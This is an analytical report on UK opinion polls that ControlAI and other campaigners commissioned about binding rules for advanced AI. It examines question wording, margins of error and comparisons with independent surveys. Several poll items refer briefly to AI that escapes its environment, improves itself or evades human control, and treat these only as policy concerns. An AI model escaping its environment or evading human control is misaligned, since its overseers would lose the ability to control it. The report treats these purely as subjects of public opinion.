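# UK opinion polls commissioned by ControlAI and other campaigners for binding rules on advanced AI

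## Who commissioned the polls, and what did they report?

ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all tasks. In October 2023 and January 2025 it paid YouGov, a British polling company, to ask the public about laws on advanced AI. Majorities backed every measure whose result ControlAI published. The largest majority on AI safety, 87% in 2025, supported making developers prove that their systems are safe before release. In both years, 60% favoured a ban on "smarter-than-human" AI. Campaigners have used the figures to argue for binding regulation, meaning legal duties on AI developers that the state enforces, in place of the voluntary commitments Britain had relied on.

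### The client

Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI and runs it. According to ControlAI's *About Us* page, the British organisation is a private company limited by guarantee, a legal form without shareholders that many non-profits use. Its American counterpart is a 501(c)(4), a tax category that leaves a non-profit free to lobby. The staff brief politicians, draft bills, make videos and run advertising campaigns. There are not many of them: lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, put the number at 9 to 15 full-time employees over 2025 and early 2026, about three of whom worked on the British Parliament. (That assessment comes from members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI, as they declare at the top, but a headcount is not the sort of thing on which this matters much.)

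ControlAI wants an international prohibition on superintelligence because it believes superintelligence could wipe out humanity. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, describes the strategy ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence). They argue that governments seldom take bold positions unprompted and instead respond to pressure from many directions at once. They list polls, along with elections and public debate, among the ways the public exerts that pressure. They put the chance of winning a ban at roughly 10% with $50 million a year and roughly 30% with budgets on the order of $500 million. ControlAI therefore had a use for polls showing large majorities before anyone wrote a question. Most organisations that pay for polls on policy have a similar interest, which doesn't make the answers false but is a reason to look closely at what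 YouGov asked.

In Britain, ControlAI has asked for a more modest measure than a worldwide ban. In *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*, the first press report of the January 2025 poll, Perrigo (2025) quoted Miotti calling for "narrow, targeted, surgical AI regulation" that would apply only to the most powerful models. The polls cover both proposals, and support is much higher for the more modest one.

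ControlAI's funding is harder to establish. Germany requires lobbyists to disclose their donors, and its parliament's public register (Bundestag, 2026) lists donations of between €110,001 and €120,000 to the American organisation for February to December 2025. Nearly all of that came from one donor, Secure Future Research, for general purposes. The entry does not cover the British company, and YouGov had finished both polls before the period began, so it does not show who funded them.

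### How a commissioned poll is made

The client who commissions a poll chooses the topics and usually drafts the questions. The pollster may suggest changes, for instance if a question is unclear or too obviously loaded. It then puts the agreed questions to a sample of the public, weights the answers and gives the client the results. The client decides what to announce and which number to put in the headline.

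YouGov draws its samples from an online panel of people who have signed up to answer surveys, usually for small rewards. The panel is unlikely to match the population, so YouGov selects members to fit known proportions of characteristics such as age, sex, region and past vote, then corrects any remaining imbalance by weighting the answers. If a group makes up too little of the sample, each of its members counts for more than one person. Verian's *Artificial Intelligence January 2026* (2026), a set of tables from another pollster, shows how large these corrections can be in an ordinary British survey. Verian counted one subgroup of 103 respondents as 150 and another of 288 as 220, so an answer from the first weighed almost twice as much as an answer from the second.

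Tables of this kind are the main record of a poll, giving each question with its answer options and the results for the whole sample and for groups within it. YouGov belongs to the British Polling Council, the industry's self-regulatory body. For any poll whose results become public, the Council's members must disclose the client, the fieldwork dates, the interviewing method, the population represented and the sample size. They must also publish the full question wording and the tables within two working days.

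These rules require disclosure, but the Council does not approve questions in advance, and its members may ask slanted ones as long as they publish them. The rules also apply only once results are made public, so a client can commission a poll, dislike the answers and never release them. Published campaign polls may therefore be a favourable selection from a larger number. Nothing suggests that ControlAI has withheld any results, but the rules would not reveal it if it had.

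### October 2023

YouGov carried out the first poll on 18 and 19 October 2023. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) followed on 25 October, a week before the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

The proposal with the most support had little to do with superintelligence. It was a ban on deepfakes, which are fabricated but realistic images, audio or video of real people, and 86% supported it while 5% were against. ControlAI calls it a ban on deepfakes in one place and a ban on *non-consensual* deepfakes in another, which would be narrower. 79% agreed that technology companies should be liable for harms their products cause, and 78% supported a global watchdog for AI, with 8% opposed.

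Support was lower for measures aimed at the most advanced systems, but still above half. 74% agreed that public policy should aim to prevent AI from rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities, and 60% supported an international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI. The narrowest majority was for slowing the increase in AI capabilities, which 57% wanted and 24% did not, leaving 19% who took neither side. This item also had by far the most opposition among those for which ControlAI gave an opposing figure. Slowing AI down would delay or forfeit its benefits, a drawback that a watchdog does not appear to have, and about a quarter of the public seems to have objected for that reason.

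Several questions were technical. When asked whether companies should have to register large training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, 74% said yes, 8% said no and 18% did not know. When asked whether the law should regulate the creation of models as well as their use, 71% said yes, 9% said no and 20% did not know. Some 70% thought government should have the power to forbid the release of a model, and 69% favoured limits on AI models that we don't currently understand, with 11% opposed. ControlAI treats the small share of "don't know" answers to such technical questions as a sign of firm opinion. But most people have never had occasion to think about training runs, so some of the four in five who gave a view were probably reacting to the general idea of control over a technology they distrust.

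Only 12% of respondents had confidence in technology chief executives to make decisions about AI in the public interest, while 78% of Conservative voters, 81% of Labour voters and 83% of Liberal Democrats said they had little or none.

The other main finding is that agreement across parties. Support for preventing a rapid rise to superhuman abilities was above 70% among voters of all three parties, and among both Remain and Leave voters in the 2016 EU referendum. Leave voters supported the global watchdog almost as much as Remain voters did (81% against 85%) and the treaty more (69% against 60%), although one might expect them to dislike international bodies.

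Support for the watchdog was 78% in the whole sample, lower than in either referendum camp. Support for the treaty was 60% overall, no higher than in the less supportive camp. The people in neither camp, who had not voted or had been too young, must have lowered both totals. If they made up 30% of the sample and the two camps were equal in size, about two thirds of them supported the watchdog and only about half supported the treaty. This is a rough calculation based on assumed proportions, but it suggests that people who vote were more favourable than people who don't, so ControlAI's phrase "the British electorate" suits the results better than "the British public" would.

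### January 2025

The second poll surveyed 2,344 adults across the UK on 16 and 17 January 2025. By then Labour had won the July 2024 general election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but it had not yet introduced a bill. ControlAI gave the results first to TIME, where Perrigo reported them on 6 February, and also published them in its *2025 Poll Results* (2025).

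The published results closely follow ControlAI's legislative programme, item by item, and do not cover deepfakes. ControlAI describes several of the measures as ones it "championed".

- 87% supported making developers prove that their systems are safe before release.
- 82% supported mandatory testing of advanced models by the AI Safety Institute (AISI), and 82% a legal framework to hold companies accountable for harm.
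- 76% supported monitoring large compute clusters, the concentrations of specialised chips on which companies train AI.
- 75% supported a ban on AI that can break out of its environment, meaning the computer system in which its developers run it.
- 74% supported turning AISI into a regulator with statutory powers.
- 73% supported halting the quick development of superintelligence.
- 71% supported a licensing regime, under which developers would need official permission.
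- 63% supported a ban on AI that can improve itself, and 60% a ban on AI that is smarter than humans.

AISI is a government body that tests models by agreement with the companies, and it still has no power to compel them. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, a few weeks after the fieldwork. Perrigo described its conversion into a regulator as a Labour pledge, so on this item YouGov was asking about a policy the governing party had already promised.

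Trust in technology chief executives had fallen further. Only 9% of respondents told YouGov they trusted these executives to act in the public interest in discussions of AI regulation.

Checks on products before they reach the public had the most support, and outright bans on kinds of AI had the least. The exception was the ban on AI that escapes its environment, at 75%, presumably because "escape" describes an accident, whereas "smarter than humans" describes a product that some people would like to have. Support for the safety test was 27 points higher than support for the ban on smarter-than-human AI, so more than a quarter of the sample backed the test but not the ban. ControlAI's summary gives only the percentages in favour for 2025, so it is unclear whether those people opposed the ban or had no opinion.

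None of the published results measures support for a "binding AI bill". The word "binding" comes from a statement that 16 British lawmakers signed and ControlAI released alongside the poll, urging the government to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Campaigners who speak of public support for a binding bill are combining answers to several separate questions. Their summary is fair in one respect, because a duty to prove safety, a regulator with statutory powers and a licence all require legislation. But the 87% figure is for the most popular proposal, not a whole bill, and a bill that also banned smarter-than-human AI might get no more than 60%.

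### How precise are the figures?

For a simple random sample, a standard formula estimates how far a poll result is likely to be from the true figure for the population. For the 60% who wanted to ban smarter-than-human AI, the standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 2,344, which is 0.0101, or about one percentage point. Pollsters multiply this by 1.96, which gives a margin of about 2 points either way and a range of 58% to 62%. A range calculated this way would contain the true figure in 95 samples out of 100. For the 87%, the margin is about 1.4 points either way.

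The simple formula understates the margin of error because it ignores weighting. When some respondents count for more than others, a sample of 2,344 gives a less precise estimate than 2,344 equally weighted answers would. Some pollsters allow for this and others don't. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,122 American adults, has a margin of 3.9 points, where the simple formula would give 2.9. Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*, a British survey from December 2025 for which YouGov collected data from 2,911 adults, has a margin of 2.7 points after weighting, against 1.8 by the formula. It included extra respondents from some minority groups, which required heavier weighting than usual. If ControlAI's poll lost precision at a similar rate, the margin on its 60% was between 2.6 and 3 points, which still leaves a clear majority.

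The margin of error leaves out other errors that could be larger. People who join an online panel may differ from those who never would, in ways that weighting by age or past vote does not correct. This is a real possibility on a question about technology, since everyone on the panel is at ease online. The margin also doesn't account for how YouGov worded the question, and a different wording can shift an answer by far more than 3 points.

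### What changed between the two polls

Six results from 2023 have a counterpart in 2025. The wording differs in each pair, in some cases a lot.

| Subject | October 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on smarter-than-human AI | 60% (by international treaty) | 60% (by law) |
| Rapid rise to superhuman AI | 74% (prevent it) | 73% (halt it) |
| Oversight of large-scale training | 74% (register training runs) | 76% (monitor compute clusters) |
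| Control over who builds models | 71% (regulate model creation) | 71% (license developers) |
| Company liability for harm | 79% | 82% |
| Trust in technology chief executives | 12% | 9% |

No figure changed by more than 3 points in the fifteen months between the polls, even though Britain changed its government and AI systems became much more capable. ControlAI gave no sample size in its 2023 announcement, but if the two samples were about the same size, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly 3 points on a figure around 60%, before allowing for weighting. The rise on liability could therefore easily be noise. The fall in trust is slightly larger than the roughly 2 points that chance could usually produce on such a low figure. But the earlier question was about decisions on AI in general and the later one was about discussions of regulation, so the fall may not reflect a change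 of opinion.

This stability has two possible explanations. People may hold settled views on AI, which two separate samples reproduced, or they may have a settled attitude to technology companies and apply it to whatever proposal a pollster describes. The top row of the table fits the second explanation rather well, since support was 60% for both a treaty and a British law. A treaty would bind Britain's competitors too, while a British law would bind only developers within reach of British courts, and anyone who had thought about the matter would probably see a large difference between them. Settling the question would take a poll that asked the same people about both versions.

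### Polls for other campaigners

The AI Safety Communications Centre (AISCC), a group that promoted public discussion of AI risk, also reported a UK poll, in which 83% of people wanted governments to require companies to prove their models safe before release. PauseAI, a movement that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, includes the figure in its list *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks*, but gives no date, pollster or sample size. ControlAI reported 87% support for nearly the same proposal. The similar results make it somewhat less likely that the 87% was a fluke of one survey, though ControlAI and AISCC wanted much the same answer.

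Other polls cited in the same debates are American. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Its results do not measure British opinion.

Polls commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, an American group focused on AI risk, offer a more useful comparison because two of their questions closely match ControlAI's from 2023. According to results listed by PauseAI, 70% of Americans supported preventing AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities and 14% opposed it. British support was similar, at 74%. An international treaty to ban smarter-than-human AI had less support in the US, where 49% were in favour, 20% were against and about three in ten took neither side. In Britain, 60% supported the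 treaty.

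## Did the wording of the questions produce the majorities?

The wording probably didn't produce the majorities, though it may well have made them bigger. Other pollsters have also found majorities for testing and supervising AI, using quite different wording. The 60% support for a ban on smarter-than-human AI is less reliable. In 2026, when an American group offered voters strict safety standards as the alternative to a similar ban, only 21% chose the ban.

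A direct test would start with YouGov's data tables for ControlAI's two polls, but a search did not find them. They presumably exist, because the British Polling Council's rules require YouGov to publish them. The evidence is therefore limited to how ControlAI and the press described the questions, and to the results other pollsters got when they varied their own wording.

### What the descriptions reveal

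Four of the January 2025 results come with two independent descriptions of the question.

| Support | ControlAI's description | Perrigo's description |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | "a safety regime for AI development" | a law making developers prove safety before release |
| 75% | prohibiting AI that could "break out of their environment" | laws that explicitly prohibit AI able to escape its environment |
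| 63% | prohibiting AI that could "recursively self-improve" | prohibiting AI that can make itself smarter or more powerful |
| 60% | prohibiting AI that could "become smarter-than-human" | outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" models |

ControlAI and Perrigo describe the 87% very differently. Almost anyone can support a safety regime, whatever they imagine it contains. A law that requires proof of safety is much stricter, and Miotti told Perrigo that developers should not pursue superintelligent systems "until we know how to prove that they're safe", which implies that nobody knows how yet. If YouGov's question was closer to ControlAI's phrase, the 87% measures a wish for safety in general. If it was closer to Perrigo's, the figure measures support for a demanding rule, though most respondents would not have known how demanding it was.

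Neither description mentions any drawback to a law. YouGov could have told people, for example, that a law might slow medical research or give an advantage to countries without one. Perhaps it did, and both writers left that out. But ControlAI had good reason to mention it, since majority support is more useful to a campaigner if it persists after people hear a counter-argument.

Neither account defines "smarter-than-human". The closest thing to an exact wording comes from the American poll on the same proposal, which PauseAI quotes as asking about "an international treaty to ban any 'smarter-than-human' artificial intelligence". That wording leaves respondents to decide what the phrase means. It could describe chess programs, which have been better than humans at chess for decades, but ControlAI means superintelligence. Respondents who pictured a robot from a film would have been answering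 about a different law from those who pictured a better medical scanner.

According to ControlAI, one item asked respondents to choose between "the current unregulated approach" and a government-supervised framework "designed to prevent potential dangers". If YouGov used anything like those phrases, the choice was unbalanced, because the first option sounds like negligence and the second has a purpose everybody shares. "Unregulated" is also an exaggeration, since data protection, consumer and equality law already apply to AI in Britain. A more balanced question would have given a reason for each option: leaving companies free under existing law so that they can innovate, or supervising them to reduce dangers even if that slows them down. ControlAI gives no percentage for this item and says only that people "consistently and decisively preferred stronger oversight".

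The order of the questions is also unknown, and order can affect answers. In 1948 American pollsters asked whether the United States should admit Communist reporters and let them send home the news as they saw it, and 36% said yes. When the pollsters asked beforehand whether Communist countries should admit American reporters on the same terms, 73% agreed to admit Communist reporters. ControlAI reports that 72% of respondents to its 2023 poll thought public policy should treat AI "like a dangerous and powerful technology". Anyone who had just agreed with that would have found it awkward to oppose a watchdog in the next question, though the item could not have affected the other answers if it came last.

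### Agreeing with whatever is proposed

Some people agree with a statement or proposal whatever it says, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence. YouGov, in an article on its experiments with question wording, describes the concern that agree/disagree questions inflate support, especially among people with "low prior information or no strongly held opinion". Many people know little about AI law and have no strong opinion on it. Kuru and Pasek (2016), cited in a Zena article on the problem, estimated that acquiescence affects 10 to 20% of research participants.

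People will also give opinions on things they have never heard of. In an American experiment in the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues asked about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third of respondents were for or against it. In the Center for Data Innovation's *2024 State of AI UK* (2024), 40% of British adults said they had not known that leading laboratories were trying to build a superintelligence, so many of the people YouGov asked about banning one may have been hearing of the idea for the first time.

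On the 2023 question about registering large training runs, 74% were in favour, 8% were against and 18% did not know. ControlAI reads the 18% as a sign of conviction. A critic could reply that it is suspiciously low for so technical a question, and that a large share of the 74% must be agreeing out of habit or politeness.

These readings predict different results from a split-sample experiment. YouGov would put the original proposal to a random half of its respondents and ask the other half about the reverse, that companies should be free to carry out large training runs *without* registering them. People who want registration would agree with the original and disagree with the reverse, while people who agree with everything would agree with both. If a share *a* of the sample agrees with everything, real supporters of registration make up 74% minus *a*, real opponents make up 8%, and agreement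 with the reversed proposal should be 8% plus *a*.

| People who agree with anything (*a*) | Agree with the reversed proposal | Disagree with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8% | 74% |
| 10% | 18% | 64% |
| 20% | 28% | 54% |
| 33% | 41% | 41% |

Even if 20% of the sample would agree to anything, which is the top of Kuru and Pasek's range, the public would still prefer registration by almost two to one. Acquiescence would have to affect a third of the sample to produce a tie. That is possible, because the 10 to 20% range is an estimate for research participants in general and this question is obscure, but it seems unlikely.

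Hill and Roberts (2023) ran this kind of experiment on beliefs about conspiracy theories and misinformation. They randomly assigned people to opposite versions of yes-or-no questions and found that acquiescence, the tendency to agree, inflated the apparent number of believers. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, a later replication, traced part of their results to inattentive and fraudulent respondents on a low-quality online panel, and found that attention checks did not entirely solve the problem. The size of the effect therefore depends on the respondents as well as the question, and it should be smaller on a well-run panel.

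Even with a split sample, people who distrust technology companies might reject the reversed proposal simply because it would leave the companies alone, without having any view on training runs. YouGov could check this by using Bishop's method and asking whether companies should have to register a procedure that doesn't exist. If 70% said yes to that as well, the 74% would be evidence only of a general wish to control AI companies, not of views on this particular rule.

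The 2025 poll gives some evidence that respondents were not just saying yes. Support ranged from 60% for a ban to 87% for a safety test. People who agree with everything would add about the same amount to each figure, so their answers can't account for the 27-point gap.

### "Ban" is a harsh word

A well-documented wording effect probably worked against ControlAI. In 1941 Donald Rugg reported an experiment in which 54% of Americans with an opinion would *forbid* public speeches against democracy, while 75% of a comparable group would *not allow* them, although the two answers mean the same thing in practice. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s and again found a large gap, though by then far fewer people wanted to restrict such speeches. The usual explanation is that "forbid" sounds more severe than "not allow", so people with weak views are reluctant either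 to forbid something or to allow it.

ControlAI's proposals use the forbidding verbs "ban" and "prohibit" for kinds of AI. If YouGov had asked whether companies should be *allowed* to build smarter-than-human AI, the share against would probably have been higher than 60%, so the choice of verb doesn't suggest that ControlAI cared only about getting a large number. How much higher is hard to guess, because the gap between the two wordings varies with the subject.

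### The slaughterhouse comparison

The best reason for suspicion comes from polls about meat. In 2017 the Sentience Institute, an American research group concerned with the treatment of animals, found that 43% of US adults supported a ban on slaughterhouses, or 47% of those with an opinion. Only about 1% of Americans are vegetarian. The institute took some care not to name itself or mention advocacy in the survey's introduction. It chose not to reverse many of the statements, to limit confusion, but conceded that this might have been a mistake.

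Sceptical researchers at Oklahoma State University repeated the question and got much the same answer. They then asked supporters whether they had known that they couldn't eat meat without slaughterhouses. More than a quarter said no, and excluding them reduced support from 47% to 34%. Probably even more had misunderstood, since people don't like to admit agreeing to something they hadn't understood.

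*Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, reports a survey that presented the slaughterhouse ban as a proposal from members of Congress, defined a slaughterhouse, and gave a short argument on each side. Respondents read that supporters thought killing animals was wrong, while opponents thought people had a right to eat meat and that humane slaughter was possible. Support fell to 20.4%, and to 7.9% in a group who also had to explain their answer. These samples had only 350 people each and wide margins of error, but a second survey of 2,698 people, which also gave arguments and asked for reasons, found 15.7% in favour and 67.7% against.

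Repeating the same question could not have exposed the problem, because a faulty question will give the same faulty answer every time. Rethink Priorities distinguishes direct replication, which repeats a procedure exactly, from conceptual replication, which looks for the same result by a different procedure. The close match between ControlAI's polls of 2023 and 2025 is mostly direct replication, since the same pollster put similar proposals to the same sort of panel for the same client. It shows that the results are repeatable, but not whether they would hold up if respondents heard opposing arguments.

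David Moss, who contributed to the slaughterhouse study, expects a smaller gap between stated and real support on AI. A slaughterhouse ban would take away something most respondents buy every week, while a pause in AI development would take away nothing they can see. People may also say they object to factory farming because they feel they ought to, and Moss sees less of that pressure on AI. In a 2023 poll of American adults, Rethink Priorities looked for signs of it by asking people how many others believed that AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years. The reasoning was that people who hide an embarrassing opinion will still attribute it to others. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while 9% said they held the belief themselves. The difference might mean that a few people hid their belief, or only that respondents were bad at guessing. The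 result does not support the idea that people exaggerate their fears to please a pollster.

Moss's point about self-interest is the stronger of the two, although it applies to some of ControlAI's proposals better than others. A ban on superintelligence would not affect today's chatbots, so few respondents would feel they were voting against their own interests. They would lose future cures and economic growth, but people seldom consider such losses unless someone reminds them, as an opponent in a real campaign certainly would.

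### What happens when pollsters change the question

Several American polls have included some of those reminders. In April 2023 YouGov tested three versions of a question about pausing some kinds of AI development, and support ranged from 58% to 61%. The version that included a short statement from opponents got 60%. Rethink Priorities then tried a more neutral wording, which said that "some" technology leaders favoured a pause, instead of more than a thousand, and added that other leaders disagreed. Support was 51%, with 25% opposed. The more neutral wording therefore lowered support by 7 to 10 points, but the pause still had twice as many supporters as opponents.

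Answers to vaguer questions vary more between polls. Monmouth University found in January 2023 that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, while 41% expected more harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities found 48% expecting more good and 31% more harm. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and offered fewer possible answers, either of which may explain the difference. Rethink Priorities warned that polls on such an unfamiliar subject might be collecting "pseudo-opinions". Even so, its respondents were both more hopeful about AI than Monmouth's and more likely to want a federal agency to regulate it (70% against 55%), so support for regulation doesn't seem to depend on frightening people first.

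AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely US voters, provides the most useful evidence on bans. The institute is not neutral, since it describes its core mission as demonstrating that the public has valid concerns about AI and wants regulation. But its survey varied the alternatives, which ControlAI apparently did not do.

| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
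|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Mandatory standards or temporary ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |

The ban would have applied to systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. It won 63% to 17% against no regulation, close to the 60% that ControlAI reported for its own ban, but lost by 45 points against mandatory standards. Most people who preferred a ban to no regulation evidently wanted some action and were happy with less than a ban. The AI Policy Institute found the same pattern on local data centres, where support for a ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included safety rules.

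Yet 82% of the same voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. This is far higher than the 21%, partly because the ban applied to anything more powerful than today's models, a much lower threshold. The standards option also promised guardrails to stop AI from evading human control, so voters worried about this could choose it and still have their concern addressed. And the 82% came from an agree/disagree question, the format most open to acquiescence. All three questions in that format scored above 80%, while single proposals that voters could support or oppose scored between 59% and 71%. The subjects differed, so the format can't explain the whole gap.

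ControlAI's 60% is therefore a poor guide to how many people would choose a ban over strong regulation, because respondents in Britain could support the ban, the licence and the safety test one after another without ranking them. Mandatory oversight, by contrast, had majority support in all eight of the AI Policy Institute's wordings. Support ranged from 59% to 78% and always outnumbered opposition by at least five to two. In Britain, Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* also found majorities for regulation on several questions that set safety against economic opportunity.

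### The charge of leading questions

Critics have attacked other campaign polls much more fiercely. In 2026 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, criticised a survey by Blue Rose Research, which tests messages for the Democratic Party. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* objects that respondents had to choose between helping workers at the expense of technology companies' profits and helping the companies even if they eliminated jobs. Most people will side with the workers, and the answer reveals little about AI policy. ITIF also objects to loaded language about an economy "already rigged for the elite", and to a test advertisement claiming that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years.

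The objection about false choices would apply to ControlAI's contrast between an "unregulated approach" and one that prevents dangers, if YouGov's wording resembled the summary. ITIF also accuses Blue Rose of leading with the 69% who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful and burying a nearly even split between optimists and pessimists about AI's future. ControlAI's 2025 summary is open to a milder version of this complaint because it omits the percentages opposed. Nothing suggests that YouGov gave respondents false information of the kind ITIF found in the advertisement. ITIF has its own position to defend, and ControlAI would dispute its view that superintelligence is a "science-fiction hypothetical". But ITIF accepts that pollsters did not invent the public's anxiety about AI.

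None of these criticisms was aimed at ControlAI, and no published criticism of the wording of its British polls has come to light. An opinion piece for BGR, a technology news site, discussed the January 2025 results without questioning them. It found "nothing wrong" with the 87% who wanted proof of safety, but called a ban on smarter-than-human AI "a futile endeavor" because other countries would build it anyway. YouGov could have put this argument against the policy to respondents before asking whether they still wanted the ban.

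## Do polls by other bodies find the same?

Surveys that ControlAI had no part in, including some for clients with very different aims, also show that most of the British public wants legal controls on AI and tests before release. There is less evidence about public views on superintelligence. In the best independent poll, from 2024, 51% thought that trying to build it was a bad idea, compared with the 60% who told YouGov they would ban smarter-than-human AI. When people say what worries them about AI, they mostly name fraud, fake images and lost jobs, and only a minority think first of human extinction.

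### Regulation

The closest thing to an independent check on ControlAI's 87% is a September 2025 poll of 1,928 UK adults by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. According to Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*, 89% agreed that companies should not roll out AI products until they are proved safe, "even if this slows things down". That wording mentions a drawback, though a mild one, which ControlAI's questions apparently did not. People's tendency to agree with survey statements may still have inflated the figure. The statement also covered all AI products, from shop chatbots to hospital scanners, so the 89% doesn't measure support specifically for rules on the most powerful models. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, set up the institute, which doesn't sell AI but does argue for stronger regulation.

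It also worked with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to survey 3,513 UK residents. Greenberg reported in *UK Public Wants More Regulation to Feel Okay About AI* that 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. This is a weaker test of demand for regulation, because a law can reassure people who would never have asked for it.

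It is harder for respondents to agree out of politeness when they must choose between two positions. Diffusion's December 2025 survey, which used YouGov's panel, asked whether leading AI companies should manage safety voluntarily or government should have powers to investigate, audit and halt risky systems. *What the UK public thinks about AI* reports that 78% chose government powers, 10% chose the companies and 11% were not sure. Respondents were much more divided on two other questions in the same format, so they were not simply picking the more cautious option every time. On a national digital ID, 51% were against and 35% in favour, and on sharing anonymised NHS data with private companies, 48% were against and 41% in favour.

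The word "risky" probably raised support, since hardly anyone wants risky systems to continue. But 85% also said the UK needed stronger laws to make AI safe and secure, while 10% preferred voluntary industry guidelines.

Diffusion is not neutral either. It uses the report to advise supporters of regulation on how to win people over, including which phrases work best. Its sample may also have included too few Conservatives, because only 15% remembered voting for the party in 2024, when 24% of voters did. Diffusion blames faulty memory, which is plausible seventeen months after an election. Even if the sample was short of Conservatives, a shortage of that size could not have produced a lead of 68 points.

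The Tony Blair Institute, by contrast, wants Britain to adopt AI faster, and it has taken large donations from Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle. In June 2025 it surveyed 3,727 UK adults with the pollster Ipsos. Diffusion reports that a majority thought government, not companies, should be mainly responsible for making sure AI is safe. Ipsos used a random-probability panel, which recruits people by random selection and does not let them volunteer, so the majority does not depend on the sort of person who signs up to answer surveys.

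Verian, which also uses a random-probability panel, did not ask about regulation in its poll of 1,427 British adults on 12 to 15 December 2025, but its results help check whether YouGov's panel has too many people who like technology. If it does, AI use should be higher among YouGov's panel members than among Verian's respondents. Verian's *Polling Methodological Note* (2026) reports that 66% of respondents used AI tools at least occasionally, while 60% of the YouGov panel members in Diffusion's December 2025 survey had ever used one. Verian's interviews were also online, and only 24% of the people it invited took part, so neither survey is much of a guide to people who avoid the internet.

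Other campaigners get similar results. In March 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation, which works against child sexual abuse material, found that four in five UK adults favoured mandatory testing for AI-related harms before release (Figueiredo, 2026, *AI-specific regulation backed by four in five UK adults, survey shows*).

### A think tank that favours light regulation

The most useful comparison is the Center for Data Innovation's 2024 survey, which the polling company Public First carried out. The Center is part of ITIF, the think tank that attacked campaign polls as propaganda, so it had no reason to want big majorities for AI law. Public First did the fieldwork between ControlAI's two polls, before the prime minister called the 2024 general election.

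*What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Baron and colleagues, 2024) describes three policies similar to ones in ControlAI's polls and includes a comparable question on the pace of development.

| Policy | Dupont and colleagues, 2024 | ControlAI |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm | 70% | 79% (2023), 82% (2025) |
| International body to monitor AI safety | 68% | 78% (2023) |
| Tracking data centres or advanced chips | 63% | 76% (2025) |
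| Slowing AI development | 40% | 57% (2023) |

Support is between 9 and 17 points lower in Public First's survey than in ControlAI's. The answer options probably explain much of this. On the first three items, people who were half convinced could say that a policy wasn't necessary now but might be later. On the fourth, people could choose to keep development at about its present pace, and 35% did, while 10% wanted to speed it up. Public First still found majorities for liability, an international body and tracking chips, but not for slowing AI down. Even so, four times as many people wanted to slow it down as wanted to speed it up.

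In the same survey, 56% agreed that the country should move cautiously before creating new laws, to avoid unintended consequences. Since majorities also wanted several new laws immediately, a fair number of people must have agreed with both. They may have seen no conflict, because a person can want a law and want Parliament to write it carefully. Or some may have been agreeing with whatever statements Public First showed them.

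### Superintelligence

Public First asked directly about superintelligence, which it described as AI significantly more intelligent than any human. Dupont and colleagues report that 21% of UK adults thought trying to create it was a good idea, 51% thought trying was a bad idea and 60% thought trying was dangerous.

The 60% in ControlAI's polls is not necessarily too high. Besides the 21% and the 51%, another 28% of Public First's respondents took neither side. The total would reach 60% if everybody who thought superintelligence a bad idea would also ban it, and a third of the undecided joined them. But some of the 51% presumably would not ban it, just as plenty of people think smoking is a bad idea and would not outlaw it. It seems more likely that some of the 60% had no firm view and went along with the proposal. The two questions also differed slightly in subject, because "smarter-than-human"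 is a lower bar than "significantly more intelligent than any human".

Only 17% wanted to ban new research into AI immediately, and 40% called that a bad idea, making it the one policy in the survey with more opponents than immediate supporters. This need not contradict ControlAI's result. A ban on all new AI research would also stop work on cancer screening, so someone could sensibly reject it and still support a ban on smarter-than-human AI. About half of the public was open to a research ban at some point in the future.

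Public First also tested the objection that BGR's writer raised against a ban, that other countries would build the technology anyway. It asked whether the UK should develop AI rapidly to stay at the technological frontier, or develop it responsibly, even if that meant slowing down and letting countries like China take the lead. Responsible development was chosen by 43% and staying at the frontier by 39%, while 18% were unsure. In a sample of 2,000, a 4-point lead could be due to chance.

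This is the weakest British result for ControlAI's position. People seem willing to accept slower AI development for the sake of safety (89% in the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll) but much less willing to accept Chinese leadership. They also dislike relying on America. In Diffusion's survey, 69% said relying on American technology made the UK too dependent on foreign powers, while 15% said it kept the country competitive.

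However, the choice Public First offered assumed that safety means falling behind, which a treaty signed by China would avoid. ControlAI's 2023 question was about an international treaty, so the 43% does not refute its result. The choice is more relevant to the 2025 question about a British law. In ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024), Ayesha Bhatti, a policy analyst at the Center, read the near-tie as showing that support for staying at the frontier was similar to support for responsible development. That is a fair reading of this one question, but the same survey had much larger majorities for liability and disclosure.

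Public First's poll is now more than two years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. Repeating its questions now would be more useful than another poll on regulation in general, where there is little doubt about the answer.

### What people worry about first

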